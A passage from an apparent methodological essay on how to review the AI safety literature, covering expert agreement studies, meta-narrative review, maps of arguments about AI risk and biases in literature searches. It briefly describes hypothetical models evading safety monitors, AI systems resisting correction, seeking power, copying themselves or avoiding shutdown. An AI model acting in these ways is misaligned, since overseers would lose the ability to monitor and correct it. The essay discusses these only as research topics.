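Godskesen argues convincingly against using one empirical scale for everything, but this doesn't rule out judging conceptual work in other ways. An appraiser could ask whether the premises are clear, whether the conclusion follows from them and whether the author answers the obvious objections. Cooper and colleagues have already had experts rate conceptual arguments in cases where there was no correct answer to check them against. Leaving everything unrated is also unfair, because it treats a carefully argued paper the same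 as a hasty forum post.

### Can experts agree on what is good?

Ratings are only useful if different experts would give similar ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide the closest evidence for AI safety in *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Such a test has no answer key, so they measured how well the models' choices matched those of experienced researchers, which first required finding out how often the researchers agreed with each other.

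Baig and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then took two proposals at a time and checked whether the one a researcher preferred was also preferred by the researchers in the other pair.

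Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. These made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts agree on these 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

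The 77% applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected because one researcher saw a clear difference, so it does not measure how often experts agree about safety research in general. The 53% is more relevant to a reviewer who plans to give every work a quality score, and it is discouraging. If one person scored similar works by overall impression, a second person would quite possibly rank them differently.

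Published papers might be easier to judge than these proposals. An appraiser can check whether a finished paper's results support its conclusions, but a proposal has no results. The researchers also scored more than the soundness of the methods. Baig and colleagues attribute 21% of the disagreements to differences over the proposals' importance, novelty and tractability, or how to weigh these, and a quality appraisal would leave most of that out. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and a completed experiment could settle some of those.

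More time would probably have helped too. Researchers had misread a proposal in 17% of the disagreements and didn't know about relevant earlier work in another 9%. They had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, because one model wrote them all and Baig and colleagues filtered out the weaker ones.

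There are also reasons to expect less agreement about published work. The ten researchers came from two organisations, both devoted to AI safety, and all did empirical work. A review team that included philosophers, AI ethics researchers and people worried about extinction would have more to disagree about. Its members would also usually know who had written each paper, which could affect their ratings. The *TASTE* figures can't show which of these effects would be larger, because nobody in the study appraised a published paper.

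The models' scores help answer a narrower question, whether a review team could hand over its appraisals to an AI system. On this evidence, it shouldn't yet rely on a model's overall judgement. The models' estimates sometimes changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, and the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the maximum, still well below the experts' estimated 77%. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random could easily score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

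Models do much better when they can test their answers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design experiments, see the results and draw conclusions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts. The test measured how well models do research, so it is only indirect evidence about appraisal. Still, it suggests giving models the parts of appraisal that have checkable answers, such as whether a paper's code reproduces its results, and leaving general verdicts to people.

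### Ways to record quality without a score

Reviewers could avoid much of this dispute by recording what kind of evidence each work provides, without rating it. A table for the monitoring example might look like this.

| Works | Kind of evidence | What the researchers tested | Did the model try to evade the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short papers | Experiment | 20 hand-written acts of sabotage each | No |
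| One longer paper | Experiment | 2,000 attempts by a model trained to evade | Yes |
| One essay | Argument | Nothing; the author criticises the design of the ten papers | Not applicable |

A reader can see from the last column why the ten favourable papers don't settle the matter, and the essay isn't marked down for having no data. The same approach would have shown the nursing reviewers that they had no trials. Choosing the columns is difficult, because somebody on the team has to understand monitoring well enough to realise that evasion matters. The method therefore still requires judgement about the subject, though not a verdict on each paper.

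One form for recording data won't suit every kind of work. Levac and colleagues describe this problem in the review of HIV and rehabilitation, which included studies, reviews, reports and commentaries. The team first sorted the works into three areas and then decided what to record for each. Reviewers of AI safety work could sort by method instead. They might record the model and the number of trials for an experiment, the assumptions for a proof, and the main premises for a philosophical argument.

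Recording whether researchers have published their code, prompts and full results would also help. Ang, Ito and Cleland (2026) discuss this kind of reporting quality in *Beyond the Map*. It is easier to check than whether the researchers are right, but a well-reported experiment can still be weak, so reviewers shouldn't present reporting quality as a measure of how strong an experiment is.

All of this stays within the descriptive purpose of a scoping review, which some methodologists want to protect. *Chart, Don't Theme* (2026) objects to the use of reflexive thematic analysis, a method for interpreting rich material such as interviews, on authors' summaries of their own results in medical education reviews. Recording who tested what, and how, involves much less interpretation.

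Descriptions don't completely remove Godskesen's worry, because some readers will rank "experiment" above "argument" even without a score. Reviewers can reduce this risk by explaining what each kind of work can show. For example, an experiment on today's models may provide little evidence about future ones, and an argument about future models may depend on an untested premise.

Review teams that want to rate quality can learn from *TASTE*. At least two people should rate each work separately, discuss their differences and record how confident they are, leaving a work unrated if they aren't confident. They should also stick to subjects they know well, as Baig and colleagues recommend for future studies of this kind. Gray and colleagues accept appraisal in scoping reviews as long as the reviewers use it to describe the literature and don't estimate how well an intervention works.

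Reviewers could save effort by appraising only the works behind the most often repeated claims, as Hagendorff did with the claim about pathogens. A team with 200 documents might need to examine only ten or twenty closely. It would have to explain how it chose them, because checking only the claims it already doubts would produce a lopsided review.

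## The case for mapping arguments instead of topics

Arksey and O'Malley admit that sorting the carers studies by type of service tended to "subsume theoretical or conceptual positions", and suggest sorting them by competing theories instead, such as family therapy and cognitive behavioural therapy. Two teams might run similar support groups but expect them to work for different reasons. Their studies could end up in the same category in the carers review, and its recording form had no column for the theory.

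A reviewer of AI safety could take this suggestion further by searching as broadly as in any scoping review but recording people's claims and their reasons for them. One such claim is that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. A chart by topic would list a paper defending this claim and a paper attacking it as two papers on power-seeking. A chart by argument would show the claim, the reason for it, the step the critic rejects, and the evidence that might change either author's mind. In the earlier monitoring example, the essay's point that none of the ten teams had tested evasion would appear as an objection to their papers, rather than the essay being listed as another item on the same topic.

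### Telling each tradition's story first

Health researchers have already developed methods for reviewing divided literatures. Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues introduced meta-narrative review in *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations* (2004), after Britain's Department of Health asked them how to spread and sustain new ways of working in health services. Keyword searches found little, so they mostly followed references and asked experts. According to *Storylines of research in diffusion of innovation* (2005), their exploratory searches found 1,024 sources, from fields as far apart as rural sociology and marketing.

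The method draws on Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists work within paradigms, which are shared assumptions about how the world works, which questions matter and how to answer them. A research tradition is a series of studies that build on one another within a paradigm. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe six phases:

1. Plan the review with a team whose members know the relevant traditions. Start with a broad question and arrange regular meetings with outsiders from the intended audience.
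2. Search informally to find out which traditions exist, trace references back to the founding papers of each, and then look for empirical studies.
3. Map each tradition separately, recording its concepts, theories and methods, the people and events that shaped it, and the language its researchers use.
4. Appraise each study's validity and relevance, and group comparable results.
5. Take each aspect of the problem in turn and describe what each tradition contributes. Where findings conflict, look for an explanation in the differences between paradigms.
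6. Discuss the results with the people who will use them and draw up recommendations.

The team found 13 traditions. Rural sociologists had studied how farmers copied new practices from each other, while marketing researchers treated adoption as a decision based on costs and benefits. Much of the early research assumed that an innovation is better than what it replaces, and that people who adopt it are more worth studying than people who refuse. Researchers in development studies later showed that an innovation can mean very different things to the agency introducing it and the people meant to use it.

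The method differs most from sorting by topic in its fifth phase. Some management researchers had tried to measure how an organisation's size affects its readiness to innovate. Others, relying on detailed qualitative studies, thought size interacts with other factors so unpredictably that there is no general effect to measure. The two groups disagree about whether a general effect exists, but a table of results would make their disagreement look like a set of inconsistent findings.

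*RAMESES publication standards* (Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2013) sets out 20 items, agreed by a panel of 33 people, that a report of a meta-narrative review should contain. It also lists six principles, of which pluralism bears most on AI safety. Under this principle, reviewers should judge each study as a competent peer reviewer from its own tradition would. They might look for randomised trials in clinical epidemiology and for theory-driven qualitative studies in critical sociology. They still reject work that lacks rigour, but not for failing to meet another tradition's standards.

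This largely answers Godskesen's worry that a scale made for experiments will underrate good conceptual work. However, everyone in a tradition can miss the same flaw. If all ten teams in the monitoring example came from a tradition where hand-written tests were normal, a peer reviewer from that tradition might pass all ten papers. Comparing traditions could expose the problem if the review also covered a field such as computer security, where testers are used to playing the attacker.

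Wong and colleagues give an example of how such a comparison can help policy makers. Britain's national programme for health service computing seemed to assume that electronic patient records would make clinical work more efficient and replace most paper. A meta-narrative review found much research suggesting otherwise. The records may speed up audit and billing but often slow clinical work, and smaller local systems may often do better than large ones. A manager could compare these findings with the programme's assumptions one by one.

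### Building a new theory from the literature

In a critical interpretive synthesis, the reviewers go further and develop a theory. Dixon-Woods, Cavers and colleagues devised the method for a review of how vulnerable groups in Britain get health care, and described it in *Conducting a critical interpretive synthesis of the literature on access to healthcare* (2006). They began with an open question and didn't settle on a definition of "access" until late in the review. At one stage their searches had produced over 100,000 records. They gave up on including everything and assembled a pool of about 1,200 records to sample from. They first chose papers clearly about access, then picked others to test and extend the theory as it developed. They excluded only about 20 papers as fatally flawed, because a weak study can still contain a useful idea. Their analysis of access for disadvantaged people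 used 119 papers.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues objected that many of the studies they read measured access by how much care people used, which relies on untested assumptions about the right level of use. They proposed "candidacy", the way patients and health services settle between them who is eligible for care. A patient has to recognise a symptom as worth treating, find a service and get to it, and make a convincing case to a professional. The professional then decides what to offer, and the patient may refuse it. Outpatient clinics are harder for patients to use than emergency departments, since patients may need a referral, a stable address and the ability to read. This helps to explain why poorer people use emergency services more and preventive services less.

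A team could use the same method to question a measure widely used in AI safety, such as a model's score on a safety benchmark. But the result would depend heavily on who was on the team. Dixon-Woods and colleagues do not claim that others could reproduce their review, and they accept that a different team might have produced a different theory from the same papers. They defend their theory as plausible, grounded in the evidence and able to generate testable hypotheses. That defence may not satisfy readers in a field split into camps, who would probably suspect the reviewers of favouring their own side. Hagendorff's dismissal of existential risk shows how easily a review can raise that suspicion.

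Reviewers can limit the problem by starting from a published framework. *A critical interpretive synthesis of the constructed identities and experiences of refugees* organises papers by the five dimensions of an existing theory of access, and criticises those categories while using them. For AI safety, though, meta-narrative review looks like the better starting point, because reviewers have to describe each position in its own terms before they compare it with the others.

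### Maps of arguments about AI risk

Researchers have made a few attempts to map the arguments about AI risk directly. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) diagrams important and controversial hypotheses and links them to related hypotheses, problems and proposed solutions. Cottier and Shah hoped the diagram would help researchers find where they disagreed and discuss it more productively. A later project, Modeling Transformative AI Risk, aimed to turn the diagram into a model in which people could assign probabilities to the disputed claims.

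Cottier and Shah warn that the diagram covers neither every argument nor all of AI alignment. They also left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as orthogonality (the idea that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal) and the assumption that people will deploy AI where mistakes could be catastrophic. Leaving these out makes sense in a diagram for colleagues, but an outsider who thinks the worry is misguided may reject these premises. A reviewer who wanted to show why the outsider disagrees would have to put them back.

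*Why They Disagree*, a more recent working paper from the business school INSEAD, covers people whose views are further apart. It analyses what people said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast and splits the views of "doomers" and "boomers" into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. This division is useful because each kind of premise needs a different response. Two people who mean different things by "safe" can agree on a definition, and an experiment may settle a question of fact, but neither will help if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

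### Putting the two sides to work together

A map drawn from texts doesn't show which disputed claim would change anyone's mind. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out, usually by designing a test that both accept as fair. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after an earlier tournament had left a disagreement unexplained. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good records of prediction. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

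For the follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The paper defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good.

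Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also proposed cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030. The table gives the median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
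| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of extinction or other very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups barely converged on the main question, and some of the movement had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention policy makers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. In their other answers, both groups expected very capable AI this century and thought it could well end badly. They differed mainly over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society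 would respond.

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or another organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find before 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant by an average of roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

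The arithmetic of forecasting helps explain why this figure is so small. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance of such a finding. If the finding appears, the concerned forecaster moves to 45% and the sceptic to 3%, a gap of 42 points. If it doesn't, they move to 20% and 0.5%, a gap of 19.5 points. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is 24 points, the same as it is now. A crux can narrow the gap on average only if the two also disagree about how likely the finding is.

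The cruxes still helped explain each side's reasons. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them. The concerned group cared most about questions related to alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes for both groups. These findings are more useful to someone choosing what to study next than a count of papers on each topic.

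Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the results noticed an exception. The concerned group began its own summary by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics left this point out of their summary of the concerned position. If people can miss an opponent's main argument after weeks of discussion, a reviewer working alone from papers could easily miss it too.

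Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually end in agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave complicated answers. One participant had learned when each side's intuition holds. Knowing that would help a reader of a literature review, even if neither side had changed its mind.

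### Cost, spokesmen, balance and age

Mapping arguments takes a lot of time. If each of the 22 participants spent the median number of hours, together they spent about 1,200 hours on what was mainly one question, not counting the organisers' time. Greenhalgh and colleagues' review took from October 2002 to December 2003. A team with 200 documents couldn't map every claim in them this way. It could chart most of the literature by topic and map only the few claims that the main disputes depend on, though it would then need to explain how it chose them. AI systems might also reduce the time needed. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe using AI in a dispute among psychologists. People would still need to check the output, as they did in the MIT mapping of safety measures.

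The Forecasting Research Institute's choice of participants is harder to defend, because a different 22 people could have produced different cruxes. Its sceptics were mostly skilled generalists, so their views may not match those of AI researchers who doubt the risk. The concerned group came largely through one funder and one movement. The study also had no separate group for people who worry mainly about discrimination or surveillance, some of whom might reject the question itself.

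Meta-narrative reviewers partly avoid this problem by working from the texts that shaped each tradition, and Wong and colleagues suggest asking experts within the tradition whether the reviewers' account of it is valid. Somebody still has to decide which traditions to include. Wong and colleagues concede that every such review covers some aspects of a subject in detail and neglects others, and want reviewers to say which.

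Mapping arguments can also create false balance, because two positions set side by side can look equally well supported. A reader of the table above might think that experts are evenly divided, but the sides are equal because the organisers recruited 11 people for each. Reviewers can reduce this risk by showing how strong the support for each position is. Greenhalgh and colleagues graded the evidence for each of their conclusions on a scale from "strong direct evidence" to "no evidence", and separately considered whether it came from health services or from elsewhere. A reviewer of AI safety could similarly distinguish a claim supported by several good experiments from one that rests on an analogy.

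Grading evidence works less well for the largest disagreements. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans. The concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that people who predict a break with the past need longer arguments because they have to explain why it will happen. No evidence scale shows which starting point is right, so a reviewer should describe both without choosing between them.

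Finally, a map of arguments goes out of date. The forecasts in the table are from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. On questions with answers due by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts in the earlier tournament were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. But arguments probably go out of date more slowly than results. The claim that power helps with almost any goal doesn't depend on which model is newest, and if the map records what each claim rests on, a reviewer can update the parts that new evidence affects. If cruxes have dates, reviewers also know when to check them again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the organisers' plan to use questions with answers due in 2030 to check whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

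### Using consultation to bring out disagreement

A team doing an ordinary scoping review could get some of these benefits from the consultation stage. Arksey and O'Malley found consultation invaluable for identifying problems that mattered to practitioners and carers but few researchers had studied.

For AI safety, the team could show a few people from each of the main camps a draft list of perhaps ten disputed claims, with the grounds for each. It could ask each person which claims they reject, which step in the argument they think fails and what evidence would change their mind. Each camp could then correct the team's account of its position. This would probably have caught the point that the sceptics left out, and it would take each person a day or two instead of eight weeks.

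The team should not press people to agree. Consultations often end in a shared list of priorities, as in Levac and colleagues' review of HIV and rehabilitation. Such a list is useful to a funder, but it can hide that one group accepted an item for reasons another group rejects. Where people still disagree at the end, the report should show who holds which view and why.

The PRISMA-ScR checklist leaves out consultation, so reviewers would have to decide for themselves how to report it. At a minimum, they should describe how they chose the participants, who declined, and what they changed in response to the consultation. If most of the sceptics declined, for example, readers should treat the review's account of the sceptical position with more caution.

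## Whether the choice of sources decides the result

Reviewers can only sort the sources they have collected, whether they sort by topic or by argument. A team that searches engineering journals will probably conclude that AI safety is mostly about reliable software, and one that reads forums where people worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) will probably decide it is mostly about extinction. If so, the findings of a broad survey may depend more on where the reviewers searched than on what the field is like.

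*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is the best test because its conclusion about the whole field rests on the papers they found. They argue that AI safety covers far more than existential risk, and that treating the two as the same may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

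### Search terms and exclusions

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched Scopus and Web of Science, another large index of academic work. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI, such as "machine learning" or "artificial general intelligence", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also had to contain a word related to a stage in an AI system's life. This last condition can't have excluded much, because "model", "system" and "data" all counted, and almost every abstract on machine learning uses at least one of them. The search ended on 1 November 2023.

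The databases supplied 2,666 papers after duplicates were removed. Another 117 came from snowball sampling, which means following citations from a few starting papers. The two reviewers started from 11 papers they considered highly influential, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 research agenda, and a survey of machine unlearning, which is making a model forget some of its training data.

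The search produced only 2,666 papers, which is surprisingly few for such broad terms. Researchers publish thousands of machine learning papers a year that use the word "robust", so there was probably a further limit that the paper doesn't mention. Another team running the published query would probably find many more papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383, about one in seven. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and papers about a single application that offered no wider lessons.

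The review followed guidelines for systematic reviews in software engineering, but it doesn't report appraising the quality of the 383 papers or combining their findings, so it serves as a map of the literature. It relies on peer review to ensure "a standard of quality and rigor", as did two of the teams in Pham and colleagues' sample.

### Eight types of risk

The reviewers sorted the papers into eight types of risk, building on a classification from the AI company DeepMind. The table starts with the type that had the most papers.

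| Type of risk | What the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Systems that fail when data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose inner workings people can't follow, and ways to interpret them |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices, and models that are slow to retrain when needs change |
| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals differ from what people want |
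| Unsafe exploration | Systems that learn by trial and error and may try something dangerous |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that somebody has altered to make a system fail |
| Non-stationary distributions | Systems working in conditions that differ from their training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Theoretical work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and on superintelligent AI |

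The papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that very few of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

The smallest group includes only papers that explicitly discuss existential risks, so its size doesn't show how many papers might help to prevent them. The fourth group, for example, includes papers on mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser and may have a different goal from the one its designers intended. Many people study this because they fear losing control of AI, but a paper on it need not mention extinction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My understanding of what everyone in technical alignment is doing and why* pointed out that much work relevant to existential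 risk has some other motive, and wanted people to judge work by its technical content instead.

### What the search favours

Machine learning researchers often call a method "robust" if it copes with bad data. Because this was one of only three safety words, the search brought in many papers about classifying images or records with errors in them, and these papers came first in the ranking. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not use "existential", "catastrophic" or "corrigibility" (how readily an AI system accepts correction) as safety words. A paper on extinction could still be included, but only if it also contained one of the three words.

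The safety terms don't fully explain the results, since lack of monitoring came second even though none of the terms refers to interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

The peer-review filter has a larger effect. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on LessWrong, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents said their main outlet was the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A search of Scopus and Web of Science would miss most of what these people write. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are central for some communities and that a truly comprehensive analysis would cover them. They also admit that following citations to influential preprints only partly makes up for leaving most preprints out.

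They used the filter because peer review sets a minimum standard and because they think recent debate has overshadowed decades of engineering work. The second reason seems better. According to another commenter on the same LessWrong post, some academics who work on AI safety regard the forums as an echo chamber that nobody else reads. Other commenters said that each side's work is hard to summarise for the other. A survey of journals can't also serve as a survey of the forums, but if the two groups rarely read each other, it is useful to forum readers because it covers what they have missed.

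Another of their defences is weaker. They added their own keywords to every paper and concede that this could introduce bias, but consider the effect minimal because they covered 383 papers. Covering many papers evens out random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent tendency, such as putting borderline papers under robustness.

### Showing that work exists and showing that it is central

The 383 papers are good evidence that a large body of published research on AI safety deals with problems other than extinction, and this would still be true if somebody added every post on the Alignment Forum. The choice of sources matters a great deal, however, for the separate claim that this research is the centre of the field and existential risk is at the edge, because a reviewer can change the proportions by searching somewhere else.

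It is also unclear what "centre" means. It could mean where most papers are, which is the only sense that can be measured by counting papers. Other possible meanings are where the money goes, what people in the field think about most, or which problem would do the most damage if nobody solved it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mostly make the first claim, and they stress that they don't want to diminish work on existential risk. They go somewhat further when they conclude that the breadth of the research challenges the view that AI safety is primarily about existential risk. Someone who holds that view could accept every number in the review and reply that "primarily" refers to the field's purpose. Even many papers on mislabelled data wouldn't show that the people who call themselves AI safety researchers entered the field to work on that problem.

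The dispute is partly about definitions, and a search can't settle it because reviewers need a definition before they can choose their search terms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that even sources that seem to start from a broad definition give priority to catastrophic risks. Wikipedia's article, for example, describes the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then says it is particularly concerned with existential risk. The paper argues that the best conception of AI safety has no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks. If that is right, what counts as central matters less, but reviewers still have to choose search terms for Scopus.

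As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a critique of the 2025 review. Kasirzadeh has answered two objections, both more about policy than evidence. The first is that fixes for present systems won't work for superintelligent ones. Kasirzadeh replies that early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. This won't persuade people who think the first failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance to learn from it. The second objection is that talk of extinction helps by focusing attention and money. Kasirzadeh agrees that focus has value, but says it does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

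### Adding the laboratories

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) expanded their collection from 383 papers to 1,780 to compare safety research with AI ethics. The 1,397 added papers were by staff of 35 laboratories and by individual researchers. The laboratories include OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, as well as smaller organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of alignment. The new search ended on 9 July 2025. Under the same exclusion rules as before, they again excluded blog posts, which usually lack the standard records the analysis needed.

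System misspecification is the most common type of risk in the larger collection, up from third. Noise and outliers, which had been first, appear only near the end of the paper's account of safety risks. An obvious explanation is that researchers at laboratories study different problems from researchers who publish in journals. Adding papers from a different group can change a ranking even if nobody changes what they work on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 120 of the original 383 papers were about noise and 57 about misspecification, while the 1,397 new ones included 140 on noise and 349 on misspecification. Noise would lead by about two to one in the old collection, but misspecification would lead by 406 to 260 in the combined one.

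But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh changed more than their sources, so nobody can read the effect of the laboratories off the two rankings. The categories are different:

- "Undesirable behaviour" has gone, and some of the fears about advanced AI that it covered are now in other groups. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable, is under lack of control enforcement.
- "Domain-specific risks" is new. It covers dangers in particular areas, such as robots, biochemical weapons and AI-assisted coups.
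- The description of misspecification now includes inflated benchmarks and models that fit one dataset too closely. The 2025 description mentioned neither, so the group may have grown partly because its definition did.

The coding changed too. The 2025 review used the full text of each paper, whereas for the 2026 review a single coder read only titles and abstracts and could assign each paper up to three detailed categories. An abstract may not mention a problem that takes up half the paper. The 2026 collection also covers another 20 months, during which language models became a much larger part of AI research, so some of the change may come from what the journals published.

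The choice of laboratories also introduces bias, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge and tried to limit by drawing on lists in earlier surveys. Their list includes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Center on Long-Term Risk, but far fewer places like car manufacturers, where an engineer might write about braking systems. The 2025 search may have leaned towards robustness, but the additions probably favour the concerns of people who already identify with AI safety.

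Even so, when the 2025 review sorted the same 1,780 papers by proposed solution instead of by risk, methods for making systems robust and resistant to attack came first. The review notes that this agrees with the same team's earlier review. This is some evidence that the search term "robust" doesn't explain the whole 2025 result, since most of the added papers came from laboratories' websites and not from a keyword search.

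### Earlier collections

Earlier reviewers got very different pictures of the field, in one case from the same databases. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) searched Scopus, Web of Science and a computing database in August 2020 for work on AI with human-level intelligence or above. The search combined terms such as "artificial superintelligence" and "technological singularity" with words for danger, and the review accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles. The databases returned 136 records, of which 11 passed screening, and reference lists added five more articles, for a total of 16.

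Half of the 16 articles are philosophical discussions, and most are about risks to humanity in general. The risks fall into six categories: existential risk, loss of control, unsafe goals, a careless race to build the first system, systems with poor values, and inadequate management. *AI Safety for Everyone* lists philosophy last among research methods. The databases overlap, so most of this contrast must come from the search terms and inclusion rules.

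McLean and colleagues concluded that there was too little peer-reviewed work on their subject, not that AI safety is mostly philosophy. They acknowledged that computer scientists normally publish in conference proceedings, which the review had excluded. They also pointed to an earlier narrative review of catastrophic risks that cited 314 sources, fewer than a third of them journal articles. They worried that policy makers, who rely on peer-reviewed evidence, might underestimate the danger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have nearly the opposite worry, that the focus on extinction draws attention away from ordinary engineering work.

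A bibliometric study, which counts publications instead of reading them, depends even more heavily on search terms. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted work published from 1985 to 2019, using a separate query for almost every subfield. They adjusted each query until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers but doesn't measure how many relevant ones the query missed. They left out verifiability, the study of how to check that a system meets its specification, because they couldn't find a query that gave clean results. A reader of the charts could easily mistake its absence for a gap in the research.

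Some queries were also stricter than others. A work counted towards explainability if it contained a term for AI and the word "explainable". To count towards value alignment, it had to contain "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and also "artificial" and "ethics", so a technical paper on learning human preferences that never used the word "ethics" would be excluded. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability, including explainable AI, contributed most to the field's growth. They nevertheless named value alignment as the most important subject in the long term, based on an argument about AI systems more capable than people rather than a count of works.

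They warn that their queries may overstate or understate the size of a subfield, and that much interesting work appears only on preprint servers, in blogs or in blog comments. MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research for security reasons, so no choice of sources can include that work.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, covers much of what these reviews leave out. It used software to group 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers by similarity into five clusters. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. By leaving out the forum, *AI Safety for Everyone* therefore excludes theoretical work in particular, and the theoretical papers on advanced agents were in the smallest of its eight groups.

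The forum doesn't cover the whole field either. Kirchner and colleagues were studying alignment research, so they had no reason to collect thousands of papers on noisy data. A reader who took their collection for all of AI safety would overlook those papers.

Decisions made after the search can also change who counts as part of the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies which researchers write papers together. It excludes everyone with only one paper in the collection, because the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse. The remaining 4,564 people are about 22% of the authors. This is reasonable for studying collaboration, but it leaves out an engineer who has written one paper on safety and otherwise works on something else.

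Interpretability is prominent in three of these collections, despite their different sources. It drove growth in the 2020 count, and lack of monitoring ranked second in the 2025 review and was still prominent in the 2026 one. Its importance as a research topic is therefore one of the safer findings, though the same two researchers wrote two of the three reviews, and one of those two includes the other's papers.

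### Starting from engineering

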